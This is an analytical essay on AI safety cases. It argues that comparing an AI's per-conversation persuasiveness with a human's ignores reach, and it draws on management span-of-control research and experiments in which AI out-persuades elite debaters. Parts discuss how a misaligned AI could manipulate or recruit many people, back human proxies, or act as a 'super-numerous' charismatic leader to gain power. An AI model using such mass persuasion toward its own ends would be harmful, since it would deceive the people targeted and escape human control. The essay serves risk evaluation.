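# Span of control and one-to-one influence at scale: setting danger thresholds for AI leadership

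## Why does it matter how many people an AI can influence at once?

In management, span of control is the number of people who report directly to one leader. American managers averaged 12.1 direct reports in 2025, according to Gallup figures in HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026). Limited time is one reason the number stays small. A manager with a dozen reports cannot spend as many hours coaching each person and giving them feedback as a manager with six (Fortune, 2026).

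This limit does not apply to AI systems in the same way. A developer can run many copies of one model at once. Each running copy, called an instance, has its own conversation and memory and can talk with a different person. OpenAI was already running millions of instances of GPT-4 when *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer might argue that such a collection is safe to deploy.

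One way to argue that a model is safe is to compare it with a person. If a capable human could not do the damage, and the model is no more skilled than the human, then the model could not do it either. This comparison is fairly natural for picking locks or designing a pathogen. It has a gap when applied to leading and persuading people, because two equally skilled persuaders can deal with vastly different numbers of people.

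### Inability arguments

Clymer and colleagues borrowed the safety case from six British industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. For AI, they asked developers to show that the probability of a catastrophe over the deployment period stays below an agreed figure, such as 0.1%. By catastrophe they mean something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

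They explained the available arguments with the example of keeping a diamond safe from a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a credible security service may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference).

In an inability argument, a developer argues that a model could not cause a given catastrophe even if it tried and every restriction were lifted. A red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) first lists the strategies by which the model or its users might cause the catastrophe. For each strategy, the team designs a proxy task, a safe substitute that the model ought to be able to do if it could carry out the real strategy. The developer then trains the model on these tasks, since ordinary prompting can leave abilities hidden. If the model still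 fails, and nothing is likely to change that during deployment, the argument succeeds. But the red team may have missed a strategy, and better software around the model may later give it abilities it lacked in the test. Clymer and colleagues therefore want a margin of safety, which a developer can demonstrate by showing that the model also fails at easier versions of the task.

They rated this kind of evidence strong and practical but did not expect it to last, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also predicted that early safety cases would rest on a system's inability to cause harm and later ones on other arguments. The danger threshold is the level of capability above which an inability argument no longer holds and a different one is needed. If the threshold is set too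 high, a developer may keep relying on an inability argument after it has failed.

A model that cannot do something itself might persuade people to do it. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* counts persuasion among the few ways an AI without a body could cause harm in the physical world. As illustrations, Clymer and colleagues listed three strategies for capability tests, all of which depend on what the model knows or can do on a computer. A list limited to such strategies would omit what the model could do with the help of willing people. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) extended inability arguments to manipulation. They suggested using human baselines to calibrate the results and setting a ceiling on the model's success rate in each task, but they included no term for the number of people the model approaches.

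### The argument and its missing premise

Applied to leadership, with a human for comparison, an inability argument runs like this:

1. The model leads people no better than a capable human does.
2. A capable human could not bring about the catastrophe by leading people.
3. So the model could not bring it about by leading people either.

The human baseline is the human performance we compare the model's with. Step (1) is an empirical claim, and it is already in doubt for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations. But even if step (1) is true, does step (3) follow?

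Per-relationship skill, *p*, is the chance that one relationship produces the belief or act the influencer wants. Reach, *N*, is the number of people influenced in the same period. The usual evidence for step (1) concerns *p*, while step (2) concerns what a human can achieve with a human's *p* and *N* together. The conclusion, (3), is then applied to a model whose *p* is no higher than a human's but whose *N* may differ. Unless we also assume that the model leads no more people than the human does, (1) and (2) can both be true and (3) false. Adding that premise makes the reasoning hold, provided that extra skill or extra followers never make the catastrophe harder to bring about.

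A defender could reply that "leads no better" was always meant to cover the whole result, including the number of people influenced. That fixes the logic but leaves the claim short of evidence, because tests of influence mostly look at one relationship at a time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), whose methods underlie the manipulation results Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, calls manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning one between two parties. This suits the paper's purpose, since an attempt succeeds only if a particular person changes their mind. The paper also allows that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. But its experiments measure the change in each participant, so they cannot support step (1) when it covers the whole result.

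Clymer and colleagues considered how risk depends on the number of AI systems, but not on the number of people those systems talk to. If each of *n* systems had an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. They rejected this formula as naive, partly because a developer who catches one failed attempt will tighten controls on all the other systems. They also conceded that their safety arguments fit single systems far better than large collections, since it would be awkward, for example, to train a thousand systems to coordinate in a test.

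*Levels of superpersuasion* ranks degrees of persuasive power that an AI might have. One level is the charismatic leader, an AI about as persuasive as the most persuasive people in history. The next level is the "super-numerous" charismatic leader, which has the same skill and applies it to a great many people in a coordinated way. The author would be surprised if anything higher were possible. On this view, the highest plausible level differs from the one below it mainly in how many people the AI influences and how it tailors its message to each person.

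An AI's reach can also be small, as when only a small team of engineers uses the model. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that even a very persuasive model does not necessarily have unlimited reach, because platforms and messaging services can require users to prove who they are. The number of people an AI can influence at once (*N*) depends on how it is deployed, so someone has to check it for each deployment.

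Some critics would stop the argument earlier, at step (2). Lenin and Bonaparte were human and took over states, as the forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out, so an AI might do as much by helping a human proxy, or several at once. The standard reply is that such figures owed a great deal to their moment, to a war or a collapsing regime, and that most people with the same ambitions fail. The post answers that an AI could wait for its moment too, and back whichever proxies were making progress. I̶t

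 matters here which human step (2) has in mind. Those leaders had parties and armies behind them. If the human in step (2) is somebody of that kind, the step is doubtful before AI enters the discussion. If it is the sort of person who sits as the comparison in an experiment, talking to one stranger after another, the step is plausible, and the difference in reach then becomes the weak point.

### Persuading, managing and organising

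"Leading people" runs together three activities that call for different abilities and respond differently to numbers.

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning. One-to-one influence is the narrower case of changing a person's beliefs or behaviour through conversation tailored to that person. *p* applies directly to one-to-one influence, and the people influenced need not know about one another.

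Managing a person's work means assigning tasks, checking the results and deciding what to do when the plan breaks down. The worker may already agree with the goal, or may simply want the pay. Good management depends on knowing the work and giving it steady attention, so a model with a mediocre persuasion score might still manage well. *Levels of superpersuasion* treats it as a serious possibility that an AI that ran a company or a government much better than people can might gain great power over them without being unusually persuasive.

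Getting a group to act together is harder to reduce to one-to-one relationships, because people who are willing to act may hold back until they are confident that others will too, and somebody has to settle who does what and when. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats this as a powerful skill in its own right, and thinks five slightly above-average people with different talents, who trust one another through a shared intermediary, would make a formidable team even though *N* is small. Conversely, ten thousand people could be privately convinced of something and do nothing about it. How much a large *N* adds therefore depends on the catastrophe. Seizing a government building takes much more coordination than shifting a close vote, which mostly takes many separate changes of mind.

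Span of control is a management concept that applies only loosely to persuasion. The canvassers Hackenburg and colleagues recruited had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers, far more than any manager has direct reports, but those conversations were brief and happened one after another. The definition of reach therefore specifies the same period, and any comparison of reach should also state how much time each person gets.

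### Interaction time as the bottleneck

Beth Barnes made the point about time early, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, a GPT-3-era essay that draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman. She first noted that the evidence for mass persuasion was weak. Political canvassing in the United States seemed to have small effects if any, and only about 5% of Americans had switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. She argued that evolution should have made people hard to talk into important actions during a short exchange with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more, although good data are scarce.

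She argued that existing persuasion is "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time". Canvassers get only a few minutes with each person, and even a spouse, who gets years, has them with only one person. AI might therefore have a very large effect on opinion without any superhuman skill, if people came to spend long hours with AI companions, tutors or assistants. One of her test cases was a companion that, after some months, had about a 50% chance of affecting a person's opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would. She gave a 30% chance that this would become possible well before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but called her numbers "very made-up". She also judged the whole threat perhaps ten times smaller than that of more standard alignment failures.

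Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, made the same point about advertising. A company that hires a celebrity cannot film a separate advertisement for every customer, while a chatbot can tailor its message to each one. Ideas ordinarily spread from person to person, so a system that could persuade millions directly might shift mass opinion in a short time. More recently, Hackenburg and colleagues described the limited supply of human workers as a historical bottleneck on scams and targeted influence campaigns. They also noted that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so the number of exposures may matter more for mass influence than how persuasive each one is. If they are right, a danger threshold based on *p* alone leaves out the more important factor.

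There are two reasons to be cautious about the argument from interaction time. A conversation takes the listener's time as well as the speaker's, and AI eases only the limit on the speaker's. Tailoring the message to each person may also help less than expected. *Levels of superpersuasion* doubts that going from about a hundred audience profiles to truly individual messages would make much difference. If so, ordinary advertising already captures part of the advantage. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because it assumes only that many people will give an AI some of their time and that time with a persuader has some effect.

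### Eight people and eight thousand

Suppose a human deals closely with 8 people and an equally skilled AI deals with 8,000. Each has a 1% chance (*p*) of getting any one of these people to join a scheme they would otherwise refuse, and the scheme needs 50 people. The human recruits 0.08 people on average, so usually nobody joins, and even a human who always succeeded would recruit only 8. The AI recruits 80 on average. An evaluator who compared only *p* would score the two as equal. Even if the AI's *p* were 0.7%, lower than the human's, it would still recruit 56 people on average.

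## How many people can one human lead, and how do leaders reach more?

The human in the last example dealt closely with eight people, and real managers are not far from that. American managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, but a minority of very large teams raises the average. Harter's *Span of Control*, an analysis of data from the polling company Gallup, puts the median at only about five to six. While 37% of managers lead fewer than five people and 66% lead fewer than ten, 13% lead 25 or more. Much of the rise in the average came from teams of 25 or more, whose share grew by two percentage points.

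A few employers go much further. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The megamanager era* that Meta's applied AI engineering division has 50 employees to each manager, roughly double the old outer limit. Lichtenberg also writes that the average span has nearly doubled since 2013, but Gallup's own figure for the increase is nearly 50%.

### The time budget

According to Harter, a weekly conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each person is enough for useful feedback. At 30 minutes each, conversations with 12 people take 6 hours a week, and conversations with 100 people take 50 hours, which is more than most people's working week. Even at 15 minutes each, conversations with 100 people take 25 hours.

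Managers cannot spend the whole week talking, either. In Gallup's American study, 97% of them also had work of their own, such as serving customers or contributing to the team's projects, and it took up a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week that leaves 24 hours, enough for 48 half-hour conversations if the manager does no planning, hiring or reporting to superiors. A manager at Meta's ratio would need 25 hours to hold one with each report.

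If time were the only limit, a leader could therefore lead a few dozen people, several times the median. A Gallup finding seems to support spans this wide. Across seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, regardless of team size. Only one in four of the other employees were engaged.

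The finding doesn't establish that a manager can lead any number of people well by holding weekly conversations. The same employees reported both the feedback and the engagement, and people who like their jobs may judge their manager's feedback more kindly. The finding also concerns employees who got meaningful feedback, so it doesn't show how many still get it when the team grows. Such feedback is already uncommon, as only 16% of nearly 15,000 employees told Gallup that their last conversation with their manager was extremely meaningful.

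### Counting the relationships in a team

An older argument puts the limit much lower than the time budget does. In a 1933 paper, reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration* (Gulick, Urwick and colleagues, 1937), V. A. Graicunas argued that managers underestimate their burden because they count only their subordinates and not the relationships involved. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, for example, he has six relationships to keep track of. Two are with Dick and Harry individually. Two more are with each man in the other's presence, because each behaves differently when the other is there. The last two are Dick's view of Harry and Harry's view of Dick, which matter because the two will have to work together when Tom is away.

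For *n* subordinates, Graicunas counted:

- *n* direct relationships, one with each person;
- *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships, one for each person's attitude to each colleague;
- *n*(2^(*n* − 1) − 1) group relationships, because each person can appear alongside any selection of the other *n* − 1 colleagues. There are 2^(*n* − 1) such selections, and we subtract the empty one.

Adding the three gives *n*(2^(*n* − 1) + *n* − 1). Four subordinates produce 44 relationships, five produce 100, and eight produce 1,080. Twelve, about today's American average, produce 24,708.

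Ordinary managers cope with twelve people, so the formula cannot be measuring the work they do. Most of the possible groups never meet. The total also depends on the counting method, since eight subordinates produce 283 relationships if each pair and each group counts once instead of once for every member. Graicunas reached his recommended maximum of five subordinates, and most probably only four, by assuming that a supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. His own table gives those same numbers for four subordinates, so he had assumed the limit rather than derived it.

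Graicunas allowed an exception that is more useful than his limit, which is that a manager can supervise more people if their work does not overlap. For example, the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them led similar brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. If there are no cross or group relationships at all, only the *n* direct ones remain, so the burden grows in proportion to the number of people.

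In one-to-one influence, the people being influenced usually don't know each other. A canvasser or a confidence trickster talks to people who have mostly never met, and doesn't need to manage the relationships among them. The time an influencer has is therefore a better guide to how many people one human can influence than a manager's span of control, which will understate the number. If the influencer wants all those people to work together, the relationships among them have to be managed too.

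### No correct number

In the 1940s, writers on administration treated the narrow span as a settled principle. Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, compared it to a proverb because it conflicts with an equally plausible principle, that an organisation should have as few levels as possible. In a large organisation with narrow spans, two people in different departments who need a decision must pass the question up through the levels to a superior they share, then wait for the answer to come back down. Wider spans remove some of those steps but weaken each manager's control.

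Simon illustrated the conflict with two reports on how to run a small health department. The first objects that all eleven employees answer directly to the health officer, who gets absorbed in clinic details, and proposes a head nurse and a chief inspector to take some of the load. The second finds that these two posts cause delay and needless review, and proposes abolishing them so that nine people answer to the health officer. Both proposals sound sensible, and a rule favouring narrow spans supports the first without showing that it is better.

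Advocates of narrow spans had suggested three, five and even eleven as the right number, and Simon complained that they never explained how they chose it. His complaint is slightly unfair to Graicunas, who did offer an explanation, but it applies fairly well to the figures of 12 and 28, which Graicunas left unexplained. Anyone using a human span to set a safety threshold has the same difficulty. Theory does not provide the number, so it has to come from what people do in practice, along with a description of the work and the time each person gets.

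### Does leadership get worse as spans widen?

Hospital restructuring left many nurse managers in charge of far more staff than before. In *Effects of Leadership and Span of Control on Nurses' Job Satisfaction*, McCutcheon, Doran and colleagues (2009) studied 41 nurse managers, 717 nurses and 680 patients in seven hospitals. Nurses and patients were less satisfied where spans were wider. Transformational leaders, who inspire people with a shared purpose, and transactional leaders, who reward agreed results, both increased satisfaction, but less so when they led more people. Managers who stepped in only when something went wrong, or who hardly led at all, lowered nurses' job satisfaction more when they had a large staff. The researchers concluded that no leadership style could overcome the effects of a very wide span.

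*Individual and Organizational Factors Associated with Nurse Manager Success* compared the best and worst performers in a large American sample. Wider spans again went with worse outcomes, and giving managers support staff did not fully solve the problem. Managers with few subordinates could run several units effectively, which suggests that the number of people matters more than the number of places or activities.

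These are correlations, and hospitals may differ in other ways that affect both spans and satisfaction. Satisfaction is also not the same as obedience or belief. The results do not necessarily conflict with Gallup's. A good weekly conversation may work equally well in a team of 6 and a team of 60, but the manager of 60 may hold far fewer of them.

Research on leader-member exchange, the quality of the working relationship between a leader and each subordinate, suggests how this might happen. In the 1970s, George Graen and colleagues proposed that because leaders are always short of time, they build close relationships with a few subordinates and deal with the others more formally. If so, a leader with a wider span may stay just as close to those few and deal formally with many more people, rather than having a slightly worse relationship with everyone.

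A human's per-relationship skill (*p*) probably falls as their reach (*N*) grows. A persuasion experiment that gives a human one listener at a time measures *p* under the best conditions, and the same person trying to lead a hundred people would probably have a lower *p* with most of them. Combining *p* from the experiment with *N* from a large organisation would make the human look stronger than any real person.

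Dunbar's number is the best-known proposed limit on how many relationships a person can maintain. In 1992 the anthropologist Robin Dunbar related group size to brain size across primates and extended the trend to humans, estimating a group size of about 150. In *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed* (2021), Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind repeated the analysis with other statistical methods. Their estimates of the average ranged from 16 to 109, with 95% intervals reaching as low as 2 and as high as 520, and they concluded that it was futile to name one number. The number of people one person can lead may also differ from the number they can maintain relationships with.

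### Several conversations at once

A manager usually meets people one after another, but in text chat a person can talk to several at once because each of them takes time to read and type. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) describes this at a telecommunications company's contact centre, where agents help one customer while waiting for another to reply.

Even in text chat, a service worker handles only a few conversations at once. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 chats between customers and 647 service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. The workers handled 3.14 chats at once on average. A chat lasted a little under eight minutes, of which the worker spent about 248 seconds on that customer and 213 seconds elsewhere. Most of these chats should have been fairly easy to handle simultaneously, since workers followed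 decision trees with prepared responses. Their pay also rose with the number of chats they resolved, so they had a reason to take on more.

Each additional conversation a person handles at once makes the others worse. In *When More Is Less*, Goes and colleagues (2018) studied a large American service firm whose customers could not see how many other people their agent was helping. Agents who handled more chats at once took longer to answer and solved fewer problems, and their customers were less satisfied.

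*When Human Multitasking Meets Agentic AI* (Chen, Yang and Fu, 2026) measured how multitasking harmed service at a Chinese smart-home company where human agents worked alongside AI. Busy agents might differ from idle ones in other ways, so the researchers isolated the effect of multitasking using short-term changes in how many chats an agent's colleagues completed. Each additional unit of multitasking lengthened the delay before a reply by 1.7 seconds and worsened customers' emotion by about 1.14%.

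A randomised experiment at Alibaba suggests that the damage is partly reversible. The company gave some of the Taobao workers an AI agent to handle simple, standardised chats under their supervision, which made up only about 6% of all chats. In the chats that still needed a human throughout, these workers switched to other customers less often than before. Customers rated those chats 0.09 points higher on a five-point scale than the chats of workers without the AI, and the chats were 1.8% shorter. The improvement was small, as one would expect when the AI took over so little of the work.

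Adding a fourth conversation harms the other three very little, so it often makes sense for the firm. But the harm adds up with each further conversation, and a persuader has more to keep track of than a service agent with a decision tree: what each person believes, what they have already objected to, and what they were promised last time. The limit of three or so for short service chats is probably a generous estimate of how many serious attempts at persuasion one human could carry on at once.

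### Layers and deputies

People have nevertheless led armies, churches and companies of many thousands, mainly by leading people who lead others. If a leader has 8 deputies, and each person in every layer leads 8 more, the leader deals closely with only 8 people but reaches 64 in the second layer, 512 in the third and 4,096 in the fourth.

According to Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, reaching *N* people takes log *N* / log *S* layers, rounded up to a whole number, if every manager has a span of *S*. For *N* = 4,096 and *S* = 8, that is exactly 4 layers.

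The table shows how the span changes the size of the hierarchy. Its last column assumes that 90% of the leader's intention survives each step down.

| Span (*S*) | Layers needed to reach 4,096 people | Deputies in between | Intention that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,364 | 53% |
| 8 | 4 | 584 | 66% |
| 16 | 3 | 272 | 73% |
| 64 | 2 | 64 | 81% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

No human could lead closely with the span in the last row. A single half-hour conversation with each person would take 2,048 hours, or about 51 weeks at 40 hours a week.

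Spans in real hierarchies vary by level. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (Keren and Levhari, 1979) models an organisation that tries to limit both its wage bill and the delays in its decisions, and finds that spans should generally widen towards the bottom. The British general Sir Ian Hamilton, whom Graicunas quoted, had reached a similar rule from experience, with groups of three near the top of an army and groups of six near the bottom. Hamilton also described a politician who took over munitions in wartime, gave seventeen subordinates direct access to himself, and nearly died of overwork.

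Farach mainly models how AI tools affect the number of people a human manager can lead. Each subordinate uses up a share *c* of the manager's time, so the largest possible span is 1/*c*. If each person takes half an hour of a 40-hour week, the share is 1/80 and the manager can lead 80 people. AI tools can reduce the routine part of that half-hour, such as scheduling and progress reports. If each person still needs six minutes for decisions that only the manager can make, the span can approach 400 but not exceed it. Without such a minimum, the span can grow without limit. The model shows why better tools might not remove the limit on human spans, but we can't use it to predict how far those spans will widen, because Farach assumed the minimums and did not measure them.

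### Control loss

Deputies have to understand what the leader wants, remember it, agree with it and explain it to others. Control loss is the weakening or distortion of a leader's intentions as they pass down through the layers. The economist Oliver Williamson made it central to a 1967 model of why firms do not grow forever.

Williamson drew on experiments in which the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or picture along a chain. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy, and the owl ended up as a recognisable cat. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings. The people in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

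In the model, α is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Williamson assumed that losses accumulate and that nobody further down repairs them. If α is 0.9 at every step, about 66% of the original intentions survive four steps (0.9⁴). The share is about 81% if α is 0.95, and about 24% if α is 0.7. The value 0.9 is an illustration, since nobody has measured a general value for α.

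The gain in numbers outweighs the loss of a third of the leader's intentions. Each extra layer multiplies the workforce by *S* and its useful effort by α*S*. With a span of 8 and an α of 0.9, each layer multiplies useful effort by 7.2, so 4,096 people do what about 2,690 would do if they followed the leader's intentions perfectly. In Williamson's model, the firm still pays every worker and manager in full, and pays managers more at each higher level, so beyond some number of layers the additional output no longer covers the additional wages. Better control at each step lets the firm add more layers before it reaches that limit.

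Information gets lost on the way up as well. The leader of a large organisation depends on summaries of summaries, and each added layer puts the leader further from what is happening at the bottom. A leader who is already fully occupied can take in news from a new department only by giving up some detail about the old ones. Williamson thought this loss would happen even if everyone shared the leader's aims, and would be worse if they did not.

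Removing layers helps only if α doesn't fall too far as each manager's span widens. The table makes wide spans look better because it keeps α at 90% in every row, but the evidence from nurses and chat agents suggests that α would fall as managers became more stretched. Two layers with a span of 64 beat four layers with a span of 8 only if each manager still gets more than 81% of the intention across. If each manager gets 75% across, only 56% survives the two steps. Firms that cut middle managers are in effect betting that better tools will prevent such a fall. Farach cites Ewens and Giroud (2025), who found that American public companies reduced their management layers after adopting AI.

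Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that control loss may limit a firm's size if employees know when their work is being checked, but that the height of the hierarchy sets no limit if they cannot tell. A leader can therefore offset some of the loss with surprise inspections, though these also take somebody's time.

Layers create another problem when the leader's purpose is harmful. Each of the 584 deputies in the table must know enough to pass on the instructions, and any of them could refuse, demand a share of the rewards or report the scheme to the police.

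### Broadcast

A leader can skip the deputies by speaking to everyone at once. A half-hour speech takes the leader half an hour whether 40 people hear it or 4 million, and every listener hears the leader's own words instead of a retelling. A speech that persuades one listener in a thousand wins over 100 people in an audience of 100,000, which is more than most managers have on their staff. Because listeners know that others heard the same speech, a broadcast can also help a crowd act together, which separate private conversations do not do by themselves.

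A leader who broadcasts can't tailor the argument to each person. Everyone hears the same one, including people who already agree and people who object to something the leader never mentions. Burtell and Woodside's celebrity advertisement has this weakness. Broadcasters can reduce the problem by preparing different versions for different groups. If *Levels of superpersuasion* is right that about a hundred audience profiles capture most of the benefit of tailoring, the remaining disadvantage may be small.

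With a prepared message, a leader still cannot respond to each listener. In conversation, a persuader can find out what is holding someone back, drop an argument that is not working, ask for a promise and return next week to see whether the person kept it. Someone who makes a speech learns little about any one listener. Speeches are also public, so a leader who promises one thing to farmers and the opposite to factory workers risks being caught, but someone who talks to them individually might get away with it for some time.

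For these reasons, large movements seldom rely on speeches alone. An election campaign broadcasts the candidate's message to every voter in the same words. It also sends canvassers to answer questions on the doorstep and adapt the message to each person, which a broadcast can't do, but it has to recruit, train and trust every canvasser.

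## How strongly can an AI influence one person?

The best evidence on AI's influence over one person comes from four experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than canvassers and champion debaters. The experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting any data.

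### AI against five kinds of human persuader

Three of the experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for the proposal, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers counted only the change beyond that group's.

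The AI persuaders were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence. The random laypeople were ordinary members of an online panel, and the selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 panel members in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten policy issues that everyone argued about, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Most returned for another experiment after coaching. In every group except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000.

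| Human persuaders | People | Average shift in attitude (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points on average. A few people could be far more persuasive than their group's average, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. None of the 318 estimates was above the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points. The statistical method pulls unusual results towards the group average, so it might understate the effect of an exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that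 chance alone would produce.

The sample did not include leaders like Lenin or Bonaparte, or even politicians, negotiators or experienced salespeople. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that such professionals might do better.

An average shift in attitude also doesn't directly measure per-relationship skill (*p*), because a shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved a little or that a few people changed their minds completely. The share of opponents who changed sides is a closer measure. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to groups of humans. Some of them might have changed sides anyway, so 48% probably overstates *p* for this task. The AI's lead of 16.5 points over the human persuaders is more reliable, because people who would have changed sides anyway would raise both figures.

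For this kind of conversation, then, a developer can no longer claim that a leading model persuades no better than a capable human.

### Why the AI was more persuasive

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each to write, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Over a whole conversation, that comes to roughly 1,900 words from the AI and 280 from a coached debater.

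Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more factual claims. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 points behind after it. (The table gives 4.6 for the uncoached debaters because it uses the AI's average over three experiments.)

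The researchers then limited the AI to about 51 words a message and made it wait about 92 seconds before replying, to match the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). At a human pace, the AI was about as persuasive as elite debaters who had practised against it, which is still far better than most people. The experiment doesn't settle whether an evaluator should slow a model down in this way when comparing it with a human.

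Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than people because it can fit more factual claims into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and human persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but their sense of being understood by only about 7.

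This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The speed limit changed the length, timing and content of messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of that number. The explanation also doesn't easily account for the coached debaters. Judging by the coaching figures, they made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI making 12. Either a human's claims count for more or the debaters were doing something else that worked. We also don't know why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

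Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

The experiment's rules may also explain some of the AI's speed advantage. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of good answers would be faster, though probably still much slower than the AI.

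### Personal information adds little

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive. They tried giving models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, training models on conversations that came with personal details such as age and party, and training a separate model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point.

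Having a conversation mattered more. The same models were 2.9 to 3.6 points more persuasive in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message. The AI can answer what the person has just said, which may be a more useful kind of tailoring than knowing their age or party. Part of the difference may also come from conversations containing more material.

Results outside politics are fairly similar. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026) gave 407 people a fictional decision they had no prior knowledge of, with an AI assistant arguing against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to side with the assistant than with the expert, even when the assistant knows nothing about them. An influencer therefore doesn't need information about each person before starting, which removes one practical obstacle to influencing many people. But these experiments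 used fairly basic facts about strangers, so we can't tell from them what an AI could do with a year of someone's private messages.

### Attitudes and actions

Most dangerous plans need people to act, and agreeing with a survey statement requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete with an AI to raise money for the same charity. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

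The AI was thus more than three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but much of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, which was less than a threefold increase. If a plan depends on how many people act, this difference matters more than the ratio of the sums raised.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested with 14,779 British adults whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to sign real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two studies and by 19.7 in the second. These figures are close to *p* as a chance of action, since about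 13 to 20 more people signed for every 100 conversations than would have otherwise.

The AI's effect on people's attitudes had no clear relation to its effect on whether they signed. The two effects were almost uncorrelated across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study (*r* = 0.05), and not clearly correlated across the eight persuasion strategies in the second (*r* = 0.18). Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could choose freely among all the strategies.

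With only 15 and 8 conditions to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation, especially since the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Attitudes and actions may still be related, but the result means an evaluator can't assume that a model that scores low on changing attitudes will also be poor at getting people to act. It also makes the number of claims a doubtful explanation for the AI's success with donations.

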